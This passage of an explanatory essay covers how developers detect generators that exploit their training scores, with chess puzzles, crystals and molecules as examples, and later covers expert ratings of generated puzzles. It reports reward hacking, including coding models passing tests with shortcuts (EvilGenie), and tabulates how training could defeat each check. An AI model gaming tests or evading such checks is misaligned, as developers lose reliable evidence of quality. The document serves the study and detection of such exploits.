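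Something similar could happen in chess. Each square is usually more likely to be empty than to hold any particular piece, so a nearly empty board may be more probable than any one ordinary puzzle, even if the reference model seldom produces such boards.

### Testing for typicality

The typical set contains the outputs whose surprisal, −log₂ P(x), is close to the distribution's entropy. For 100 flips of a coin that lands tails 10% of the time, the entropy is 46.9 bits. A sequence with 10 tails has a surprisal of 46.9 bits, one with no tails has 15.2, and one with 50 tails has 174. Checking for surprisals that are too low as well as too high therefore catches both unusual sequences.

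*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test for batches of outputs. The test averages the surprisal over a batch and compares the result with the average for the training data. It flags the batch if the difference is larger than almost any seen in batches of held-out real data. The table shows how often it flagged batches of unfamiliar pictures. False alarms on familiar pictures stayed at 5% or less.

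| Model and training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Batch testing suits a developer, who can sample as many outputs as needed. But the test could not detect the letters at all, because that model gave them almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the clothing.

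Averaging can also hide failures. If half of a generator's sequences are all heads and the other half contain 20 tails, the average surprisal is still 46.9 bits, so the batch passes although both kinds of sequence are rare for this coin. A test that compares the whole distribution of surprisals would catch this with a large enough batch, but it would miss a generator that only repeated a varied set of ordinary sequences it had memorised. A single output's surprisal is a sum over its parts, so a board that is empty except for a strange cluster of pieces can have a normal total.

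### What later work on detection found

Researchers still disagree about why likelihood fails. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume. A model can therefore give simple pictures a very high density but almost never generate them if they occupy a tiny volume. Kamkari and colleagues estimate that volume using the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary without leaving the high-density region.

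Their method flags a picture if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its intrinsic dimension is low. They report AUC, which for an ordinary detector is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for one type of generator, and the "reversed" row is calculated.

| What the detector used | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
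|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood, reversed | 0.937 | 0.013 |
| Likelihood corrected for how well the picture compresses | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.987 |

Reversing the likelihood test works just as well in the first case, so 0.936 is less impressive than it looks. The combined method has the advantage of working in both directions without the developer knowing which applies. It is much weaker on some other pairs, with an AUC of 0.655 when a model trained on CIFAR-10 has to detect photographs of faces. It also works only with flow and diffusion models, so it can't be applied directly to the chess transformer.

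Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model wouldn't solve the problem, because densities depend on how the data are described. For example, if a machine cuts squares with sides from 1 to 10 centimetres, all lengths equally likely, every square has the same density when measured by side length, but the smallest has ten times the density of the largest when measured by area. This objection applies to the atom positions in a crystal but not to a chess string, since rewriting a string in another notation doesn't change its probability.

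Even without that problem, something can be improbable without being strange. Suppose half of a set of pictures show one breed of cat and the other half are split equally among 100 breeds of dog. A model that has learned how common each breed is will assign any given dog picture about a hundredth of the probability of a cat picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses an example of this kind. It also criticises typicality because someone has to choose which feature should be typical, often with no obvious reason to prefer one.

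Likelihood is best at detecting outputs that resemble random noise. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector when unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. An entropy bonus without a KL penalty pushes a generator towards that distribution, so likelihood should be good at catching boards filled almost at random. It is less reliable for outputs simpler than the training data, such as crystals made of a single element.

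Newer methods for detecting unfamiliar outputs test something other than raw likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) says many researchers consider raw likelihood too dependent on low-level features that different datasets share. Its method maps a picture back to the noise from which a generator would have produced it and tests whether that noise looks ordinary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the slope and curvature of the log-density around a picture. But even a better detector of unfamiliar outputs can't distinguish a crowded chessboard from a new idea that a grandmaster would admire.

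### Counting features and finding neighbours

Simple counts are often more informative than likelihood. A program can count the pieces on each board, the elements in each crystal or the words in each summary, and compare the results with the reference model's. Counts of surplus pieces and single-element structures revealed two of the exploits in the chess and crystal experiments.

A count used for monitoring can be cruder than a rule used in training. For example, a developer can simply count every check the losing side gives, pointless or not, and use a sharp rise to decide which boards to inspect.

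The developer can then break the score down by feature, as Prakash and colleagues did with the number of known phases behind each crystal. If outputs with one feature account for most of the gain, the developer should find out why.

Counting features can only detect changes in the features someone chose to count. If there are many features, some will also seem to change by chance. A developer who tests 50 unrelated features and accepts a 1% false alarm rate for each has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

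Searching the training data for each output's nearest neighbour can catch copying, which likelihood can't distinguish from good imitation. Real examples held out from training can provide a benchmark for the distances. If generated puzzles are much closer to the training data than held-out puzzles are, the generator is probably copying.

The result depends heavily on the distance measure. Prakash and colleagues cite recent findings that many generated metastable crystals are duplicates of known structures or variants with different elements substituted. A search that requires the same formula would treat such a variant as new. A generator trained with distance as a reward can also exploit the measure, as the chess generator did when it satisfied a board-distance filter by moving irrelevant pieces.

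### Scorers and baselines kept out of training

A second scorer can reveal when a generator is exploiting flaws in the training score. This could be a predictor trained on separate measurements in molecule design, or hidden tests in programming.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding models, checked solutions with tests the models could see and others they couldn't. Solutions that cheated usually passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. But in three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both sets with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden tests share the weaknesses of the visible ones if both come from the same source.

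Language models can also detect reward hacking. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines material from eleven public datasets, models with no special training achieved AUCs from 0.817 to 0.962 on the main set of open-ended tasks. The four best models did worse on two datasets of long tasks involving tools. Training a model to detect reward hacking raised its average accuracy, but the gains were uneven and didn't carry over to other kinds of task.

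Even a detector with an AUC near the top of that range can raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs. If 1% of outputs are exploits, then among 1,000 outputs it flags 9 exploits and 99 honest ones. The detector is more useful for tracking a training run than for judging individual outputs, because a large increase in exploits visibly raises the share of outputs it flags. If exploits rise from 1% to 30% of outputs, the flagged share rises from 11% to 34%.

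The developer can also compare the trained generator's outputs with the reference model's own best outputs. If the score is continuous, the developer can select these with best-of-n sampling. If the score is pass-or-fail, a program can keep every reference output that passes, which is also what ideal training with a very weak KL penalty would produce. If the trained generator's passing outputs look different from the filtered ones, training has done more than select good outputs.

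Filtering takes many samples. At the chess reference model's pass rate, getting 1,000 passing boards would take about 450,000 samples, compared with 40,000 from the trained generator. The comparison also can't detect an exploit that is already common among the reference model's passing outputs.

### Detectors for over-optimised reward models

When the score comes from a reward model, a developer can examine how that model represents each output internally. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to compress every response into a short list of numbers that keeps information about people's preferences and as little else as possible. Over-optimised responses tend to lie far from the reference model's responses in this compressed space. The original detector grouped the trained model's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference response, and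 summed these distances, weighted by cluster size.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended this work with a statistical test. They calculate the average μ and covariance Σ of the reference model's responses, and then each new response's Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here, s is the response's list of numbers. The formula measures distance relative to how much the reference responses vary in each direction. Suppose two independent directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that is 0.5 from the average in the first direction has a distance of 0.5, while one that is 0.5 from the average in the second has a distance of 5.

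If the reference responses follow a normal distribution, the probability of a distance of D or more is exp(−D²/2) in two dimensions. This gives 88% for the first response and about 4 in a million for the second. The test flags any response with a probability below 1%. It should therefore flag about 1% of ordinary responses, and a higher share is a warning sign.

Miao and colleagues tested the method with four language models and 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to flag responses as reward hacking if, for example, they were overcautious, off-topic or repetitive. In their plots, the flagged responses generally had much larger distances than the others. When they optimised against a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

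GPT-4 is an automatic judge, so the results show agreement between two detectors more than agreement with people. The method also needs this special type of reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably indicate reward hacking. It can't be used when the reward comes from a chess engine or a file-size score, which have no such internal representation to inspect.

### When a check becomes part of the reward

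Each check has a different weakness that training could exploit:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How training could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Collapse | Varied but bad outputs | Add meaningless variety |
| KL divergence | Widespread drift | Rare exploits and dull familiar outputs | Confine the exploit to a small share of outputs |
| Likelihood and typicality | Outputs with unusual probabilities | Copies, and strange outputs with normal probabilities | Offset strange parts with very predictable ones |
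| Feature counts | Problems someone has listed | New problems | Switch to a feature nobody counts |
| Nearest neighbours | Copying | Dull new outputs | Change irrelevant details |
| Second scorer | Flaws specific to the training score | Flaws both scores share | Exploit the shared flaws |
| Filtered reference outputs | Changes that selection can't explain | Exploits already common in the reference model | Amplify those exploits |
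| Outliers in a reward model | Responses it represents unusually | Exploits it represents normally | Move exploits closer to the average |

The danger is greatest when a check becomes part of the reward. Suppose half of a reference model's outputs are good and half are bad, and a check passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 90% of the outputs that pass are good, so passing is strong evidence of quality.

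The developer then withholds the reward from every output that fails. After training, almost everything passes. If all passing outputs score the same, about 90% of the generator's outputs are now good, which is an improvement. But if the bad outputs that pass score 0.5 higher than the good ones and β is 0.1, the formula for the best generator multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by exp(5), or about 148, leaving only 6% of the outputs good. The pass rate is close to 100% in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to judge quality.

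Developers can still put some checks in the reward. Feng and colleagues turned their entropy threshold, distance measures and piece count into conditions on the reward, and the generator improved. But once a check is in the reward, passing it mainly shows that the condition works, so the developer needs a different check to judge quality.

Miao and colleagues use their distance in both ways. One version of their training subtracts it from the reward, so fewer outliers are expected, and GPT-4's comparisons of responses are better evidence. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred one model's responses after training with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and after training without it in 16%, with the rest tied. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also train a detector on a reward model's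 internal activations and reduce the reward of responses the detector flags. They judge the results with separate measures, such as hidden programming tests.

A check can also lose its independence when developers use it to guide training decisions, even if it is not part of the reward. Miao and colleagues suggest using their detector to choose training settings and decide when to stop. If a developer uses a noisy check to pick the best of 20 equally good runs, the winner will on average look 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. Running a fresh check on the chosen run avoids this bias.

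### Checking one hypothetical run

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a chess puzzle generator with a pass-or-fail engine score and a KL penalty. Before training, the developer sets aside 10,000 real puzzles and an engine that imitates amateur players, neither of which affects the reward. The developer also samples 500,000 boards from the reference model and keeps the 1,000 that pass. The amateur-like engine finds the right first move in 22% of these 1,000.

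During training, the pass rate rises from 0.2% to 3%. Entropy stays steady and KL divergence rises slowly, so there is no sign of collapse or widespread drift. The developer takes 1,000 passing boards from the trained generator and starts with feature counts, which are quick to compute. The number of pieces looks normal, but the losing side gives an average of 2.1 checks per solution, compared with 0.4 on the filtered reference boards.

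The developer then calculates the boards' surprisals. Only 3% fall outside the range that contains 99% of the real puzzles, so checking likelihood alone would have given little cause for concern. A nearest-neighbour search finds no more near-copies of the training data among the boards than among the puzzles held out from training.

The amateur-like engine's solve rate is a clearer warning. It solves 41% of the new boards, almost twice the share for the filtered reference boards, even though both sets count as counter-intuitive under the training score. It solves 23% of the new boards where the losing side gives no checks, which are a third of the total, and 50% of the rest. The extra checks probably delay the chess engine without making the puzzles harder for people.

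The developer changes the score to withhold the reward when the losing side gives more than one check, then retrains from the reference model. The number of checks falls because the new rule directly targets it. The amateur-like engine, which is still not part of the reward, now solves 29% of the boards, an improvement on 41% but still above the baseline of 22%. New counts show that the losing side more often gives away pieces one at a time, which delays the result just as the checks did.

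The developer could add another guard or make the amateur-like engine part of the score. Using that engine in training would remove the only second scorer, so the developer would have to find another one first. After either repair, the next step is to show chess players a random sample of the new generator's boards mixed with filtered reference boards, without saying which are which.

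## What expert reviewers judge, and where they disagree

To evaluate their chess puzzles, Feng and colleagues had eight players rate 40 puzzles numerically and three well-known chess authors review a booklet of hand-picked ones. These judgements are the closest the chess work has to a gold standard.

### Ratings from eight players

The players had Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400. They saw ten puzzles from each of four sources in random order and rated them from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect) on five scales. A program chose the "auto-selected" puzzles from the output of the generator trained by reinforcement learning. Experienced players picked the booklet puzzles by hand from the output of several generators. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

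| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 ± 0.45 | 2.60 ± 0.33 | 2.39 ± 0.39 | 2.22 ± 0.30 | 2.05 ± 0.20 |
| Lichess | 2.53 ± 0.41 | 2.41 ± 0.34 | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 1.49 ± 0.17 | 1.70 ± 0.18 |
| Auto-selected | 2.28 ± 0.38 | 2.59 ± 0.24 | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 1.96 ± 0.19 | 1.98 ± 0.19 |
| Booklet | 2.59 ± 0.33 | 2.39 ± 0.15 | 2.48 ± 0.25 | 2.56 ± 0.24 | 2.12 ± 0.20 |

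The auto-selected puzzles scored higher than the Lichess puzzles on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness, but lower than the book puzzles on all three. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that experts rated the generated puzzles above composed book puzzles on these qualities, but this is true only of the puzzles in the booklet, where people made the final choice.

Human selection seems to have mattered about as much as reinforcement learning. The average fun rating is 0.47 higher for the auto-selected puzzles than for the Lichess puzzles, and another 0.60 higher for the booklet. The comparison isn't clean, because the booklet also drew on a larger pool and more than one kind of generator.

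Feng and colleagues write that the auto-selected puzzles ranked above the Lichess ones for realism, but in their table the auto-selected puzzles come last, at 2.28 against 2.53. They also write that the booklet ranked second for difficulty, but in the table it is last. The mistakes are probably in the text, because the table gives specific figures.

The realism ratings are also odd because the players found the Lichess puzzles, which all come from real games, less realistic than the book puzzles and slightly less realistic than the booklet, which contains only generated positions. So the players were rating something other than whether a position could occur in a game, perhaps whether it looked like the result of sensible play. Positions from amateur games often don't look that way.

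### How much weight the ratings can bear

With eight players and ten puzzles per source, small differences could easily be due to chance. A rough check divides each difference by its standard error, treating the published standard deviations as the spread between players:

standard error = √((a² + b²) / 8)

where a and b are the two standard deviations. Differences below about two standard errors are weak evidence.

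| Comparison | Difference | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fun, auto-selected against Lichess | +0.47 | 5.2 |
| Creativity, auto-selected against Lichess | +0.40 | 2.7 |
| Fun, booklet against books | +0.34 | 2.5 |
| Creativity, auto-selected against books | −0.29 | 1.5 |
| Realism, auto-selected against Lichess | −0.25 | 1.3 |
| Creativity, booklet against books | +0.09 | 0.5 |

If the spread is between puzzles instead, the 8 becomes a 10 and little changes. The booklet's gain in fun over Lichess looks reliable. Its loss of realism is less certain, and its lead over books in creativity could easily be due to chance.

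The sampling limits what can be concluded from the ratings. For Lichess and for the trained generator, the researchers took pools of a million puzzles each, sorted them into seven themes, and picked the ones with the highest counter-intuitiveness scores in each theme. The ratings therefore reveal little about a typical puzzle from either source. The book puzzles also had to pass the automatic tests. Some failed because they had more than one solution or didn't fit their theme when Stockfish analysed them, so the ten that remained may not be the best book puzzles.

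The ten Lichess puzzles had some of the highest counter-intuitiveness scores among a million, but players gave them the lowest ratings for counter-intuitiveness. Players rated the auto-selected puzzles, chosen by the same rule, 0.28 higher, almost as high as the book puzzles. So the generator didn't raise its score only through tricks that work on an engine, at least among the top-ranked puzzles.

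The eight raters may not have been entirely independent of the project. Feng and colleagues thank eleven people for rating puzzles for this study and other tasks, and say their feedback helped direct the work, so some of the eight may have helped shape the puzzles they later judged.

### What the score leaves out

On Lichess, the counter-intuitiveness score correlates much more strongly with difficulty than with popularity, which suggests that it misses something. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for 12% of the variation in difficulty and about 0.03% in popularity. None of the other candidate scores, including the one that used AlphaZero, tracked popularity noticeably better.

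Popularity is a rough measure. It runs from −100 to 100, and each vote's weight depends on whether the voter solved the puzzle and on how the voter's rating compares with the puzzle's. A low correlation could also arise if most puzzles in the collection were about equally popular. But the eight players' ratings fit the same pattern. The players gave the Lichess and booklet puzzles almost the same average difficulty ratings (2.41 and 2.39), while the average fun ratings differed by more than a point.

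In the booklet project, Feng and colleagues first sorted the generated positions by score and showed the best to a group of chess players at Google. The players found many of them enjoyable, but not as creative as the puzzles in chess books. Common faults were brute calculation, very long mates, long series of exchanges, and positions where the opponent could delay the end with checks. Hoping to capture more of what people like, the researchers then wrote programs to recognise themes described in chess books, such as an attacking withdrawal, where a piece retreats to attack from somewhere else.

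Each program takes a position and its solution and checks whether the theme is present. An early version of the withdrawal detector flagged a rook that stepped back to prevent checkmate. After Feng and colleagues ruled out such defensive retreats, the detector flagged a bishop that had moved only to avoid capture. They ruled that out too, and it then flagged a knight retreat that met every condition but had little to do with why the position was won. They couldn't fix this error because they found no way to define how central a theme is to a solution. They had similar trouble with pawns that become a piece other than a queen, when the opponent captures the new piece at once.

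These errors resemble the ones the generator learned to exploit. In each case, a program checks for a feature that good puzzles usually have, but a person can see that the feature doesn't matter in this puzzle. The researchers used the detectors only to sort finished puzzles, not to calculate the reward, so the generator wasn't rewarded for pointless withdrawals that the detectors mistook for themes. Rewarding it for themes would probably have made these false matches much more common.

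Experts don't always agree on what matters either. The generated position in which White's king walks across the board to escape checks may look like exploiting the engine to one expert and like a good puzzle to another. Persson's book *Tiger's Chaos Theory* treats a long king walk as a theme worth admiring, because most players instinctively avoid exposing their king. Feng and colleagues report that some experts like such puzzles, while others find them dull because solving them takes so much calculation.

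### Three authors and a booklet

Amatzia Avni, an International Master of chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler reviewed the booklet. Veeriah and colleagues summarise the reviewers' reaction as generally positive. The reviewers liked how some puzzles combined several themes and used the whole board, but they found some positions trivial and others unrealistic. They thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies, which are composed positions with a long and exact solution, and they wanted more complicated sidelines and stronger counter-play from the losing side. Levitt wrote that the endgame compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes, though he could see the potential.

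All three reviewers admired one puzzle. White gives check with a rook, which leaves both rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White leaves the other undefended and moves the queen back to a corner, where it attacks along the long diagonal and covers the square from which Black's queen could otherwise give check. Avni noted that few players would consider the opening sacrifice first. Sadler enjoyed the geometry and thought it more typical of an engine than of a person, and Levitt pointed to the paradox of giving up two active rooks for a badly placed queen. Stockfish also takes a moment to find the move, so this puzzle has both the quality that the score measures and the quality that people enjoy.

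Apart from that puzzle, the reviewers' published selections don't overlap. Avni picked three others, Levitt two and Sadler three. Veeriah and colleagues take this as evidence that beauty in chess is highly subjective, but it is weak evidence on its own. If all three reviewers had agreed on the same 40 good puzzles and picked their favourites from these at random, they would have named eight different puzzles more than half the time.

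Their stated criteria are better evidence of real disagreement. Sadler prefers natural positions and loses interest when a spectacular sequence wins only a pawn. Avni asks for a surprising first move, a smart follow-up, and a solution that is neither obvious nor frustratingly hard. One of his favourites needs a long calculation in which Black's king walks forward into danger, the kind of solution some other experts dislike. Levitt considers paradox, geometry, flow and depth, and he praised a realistic endgame that he thought had little paradox. A score that rewards surprise above all would undervalue a puzzle like that.

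The review can't show how good the generators were on average. The booklet's compilers reviewed 50 positions for each of 43 themes, so they looked at no more than 2,150 of the 4 million generated, or about one in 1,900. The reviewers saw only a small selection of those. Two of the reviewers, Avni and Levitt, had also influenced the definition of a good puzzle, because many of the themes, and the examples used to tune the score, came from books by Avni and by Levitt and Friedgood.

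McShane (2025), an outside reviewer, was less enthusiastic. In *AI puzzles*, a chess column in The Spectator, he found many of the puzzles intriguing but no match for those of talented human composers. He showed readers two of them, the one with the double rook sacrifice and a smothered mate that Sadler had also picked. At least two puzzles therefore appealed to more than one expert.

### Chemists choosing between molecules

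Medicinal chemists face a similar problem when they decide which molecules to make and test as possible drugs. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, measured how far chemists agree. They showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which they would rather pursue in an early search for a drug. They kept the question vague to capture intuition. In two preliminary rounds, nine and then fourteen chemists each judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs that tested each chemist's consistency.

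The study reports agreement as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between chemists had a kappa of 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. If chance agreement is 50%, two chemists made the same choice on about 70% of pairs in the first round and 66% in the second. That is close to the 73% agreement between researchers who compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

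When chemists judged the same pair twice, they made the same choice about 80% of the time (kappa of about 0.6). If they had the same preferences and differed only because each was slightly inconsistent, they would have agreed with one another about as often as with themselves. They agreed less, so part of the disagreement was over what makes a molecule good. Consistency also varied by chemist. One repeated every choice in both rounds, while another had a kappa of only 0.16 in the second. These individual figures are rough because there were only 20 repeated pairs.

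*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, an earlier study, fitted a separate statistical model to each chemist's selections. One chemist chose mainly by size, preferring larger fragments, while another chose mainly by polarity. Averaging such chemists' choices gives a compromise that may not match anyone's judgement.

Between the preliminary rounds, Choung and colleagues removed pairs in which both molecules had obvious problems, because chemists had complained that these were hard to judge. Agreement didn't rise, but the agreement figures for the two rounds aren't strictly comparable because more chemists took part in the later one. The researchers then collected over 5,000 choices and trained a network to predict them. Its AUC rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 choices to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still improving.

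The learned preferences differ a good deal from the scores chemists' software already provides. No standard measure had a correlation above about 0.4 with the network's output. A common drug-likeness score came closest, and it accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The network was also better than the drug-likeness score at separating approved drugs from molecules a computer had enumerated by combining atoms, partly because the drugs were larger and the drug-likeness score penalises large molecules.

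Long carbon chains, which generators produced when they maximised penalised logP, were among the fragments with the worst predicted scores. A score learned from chemists would have discouraged that exploit, but generators could exploit the learned score too. When Choung and colleagues used it to guide a generator, they had to stop once the score neared the most extreme values in the training data. If they let the generator continue, the molecules became odd and sometimes invalid, which they attribute to the generator exploiting the score in regions its training data didn't cover.

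### Must a new idea leave the data?

A chess player or a chemist might object that this gives too much weight to the familiar. If a generator can only produce what its examples make probable, it may never find an idea nobody has had. Experts trained on existing work may also mark down something good because it looks wrong. In drug design, novelty also has practical value. *The Chemical Imitation Game* points out that experienced chemists ask whether a molecule is new enough to patent, whether they can make it cheaply, and whether the body will handle it safely. They can't answer these questions from how probable the molecule is, given known drugs.

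The chess ratings give the objection some support, because players found the auto-selected puzzles less realistic than the Lichess puzzles but enjoyed them more. Sadler's praise for the slightly unnatural position with the knight promotion also lends the objection some support.

Feng and colleagues also tested an evolutionary search, which trains no generator and can deliberately produce positions unlike those in the data. Many separate searches each start from an ordinary position that isn't a puzzle. Each search repeatedly picks promising positions from its store, adds or removes pieces at random or plays a few random moves, and discards any illegal results. It then scores the new positions for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness and keeps the best of the old and new. Early on it often picks weaker positions, which helps it explore, and later it follows the score more closely. Short searches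 with few edits tend to produce ordinary-looking puzzles, while longer ones with more edits produce much stranger boards.

Some of the strange boards have clear ideas. In one, Black can capture either of two white queens, but both captures are mistakes, and the winning move is a check instead. The guard that Feng and colleagues used in reinforcement learning would have given this puzzle no reward, because White has more queens than a game starts with. In another, a white knight gives check and Black can capture it in five ways, but should move the king instead. In a third, White can promote any of three pawns, and the only winning move is to promote one of them to a knight.

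The endgame that Levitt thought could easily have come from a real game has the same moves, and the same tempting wrong captures, as a puzzle in the booklet's evolutionary section. The evolutionary search had no rule for realism and no learned distribution to stay close to, but it apparently found a position that a grandmaster considered realistic and close to the standard of a composed study. A search can therefore leave a generator's distribution without producing something that looks strange to an expert.

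This success has limits. People picked the published examples from a much larger output, and the eight players' ratings don't separate evolutionary puzzles from the rest of the booklet. Feng and colleagues call some of the positions chaotic or highly unrealistic. The search optimises the same score as reinforcement learning, so it too could raise that score by adding pieces that merely slow the engine down.

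### When strangeness does some work

The two-queen puzzle and the crowded boards from reinforcement learning both break the usual pattern of a chess position. The two queens are part of the problem because they tempt the solver into a mistake, but the extra pieces on the crowded boards probably did little except raise the entropy bonus. The evolutionary search had no such bonus, and its boards became strange only as a side effect of random edits that improved the score.

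Chess programmers have a partial test for pieces that do nothing. Chesthetica, a program by Azlan Iqbal that composes chess problems, can refine a position by removing pieces, or by replacing them with weaker or stronger ones, in a way meant to preserve the solution. If most of the pieces can be removed without changing the solution, they were probably clutter. The test would sometimes be wrong, because a piece that offers a tempting wrong capture may be removable without affecting the best move, but the puzzle would be duller without it. Deciding whether to keep such a piece still requires judging how people would respond to it.

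A more demanding test is whether people can learn something from an unfamiliar idea. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for concepts in its network, where a concept is a direction in the internal activations that separates positions and lines of play where some idea applies from those where it doesn't. This method can find many directions, most of them useless, so the researchers filtered them twice.

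The teachability filter kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and then use it in new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns in human games could already account for them. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles and gave four grandmasters between 36 and 48 each. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better after studying the solutions. Their comments included "not natural" and "something new". If the researchers had judged the concepts by first impressions, they might have discarded some that the players could learn.

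Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The study also measured whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they enjoyed them, and a player could learn to predict a strong engine's moves without thinking its ideas are beautiful.

Still, the filters address a weakness of novelty scores. A random arrangement of pieces is new, but a student could learn nothing from it that applies to another position. An arbitrary list that can only be memorised would do well on a measure such as epiplexity, but it should fail the filters for the same reason. AlphaZero's ideas also had to work in play, because training would have removed any concept that lost games. The crowded boards did not have to meet a comparable requirement, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether a player could learn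 anything from them.
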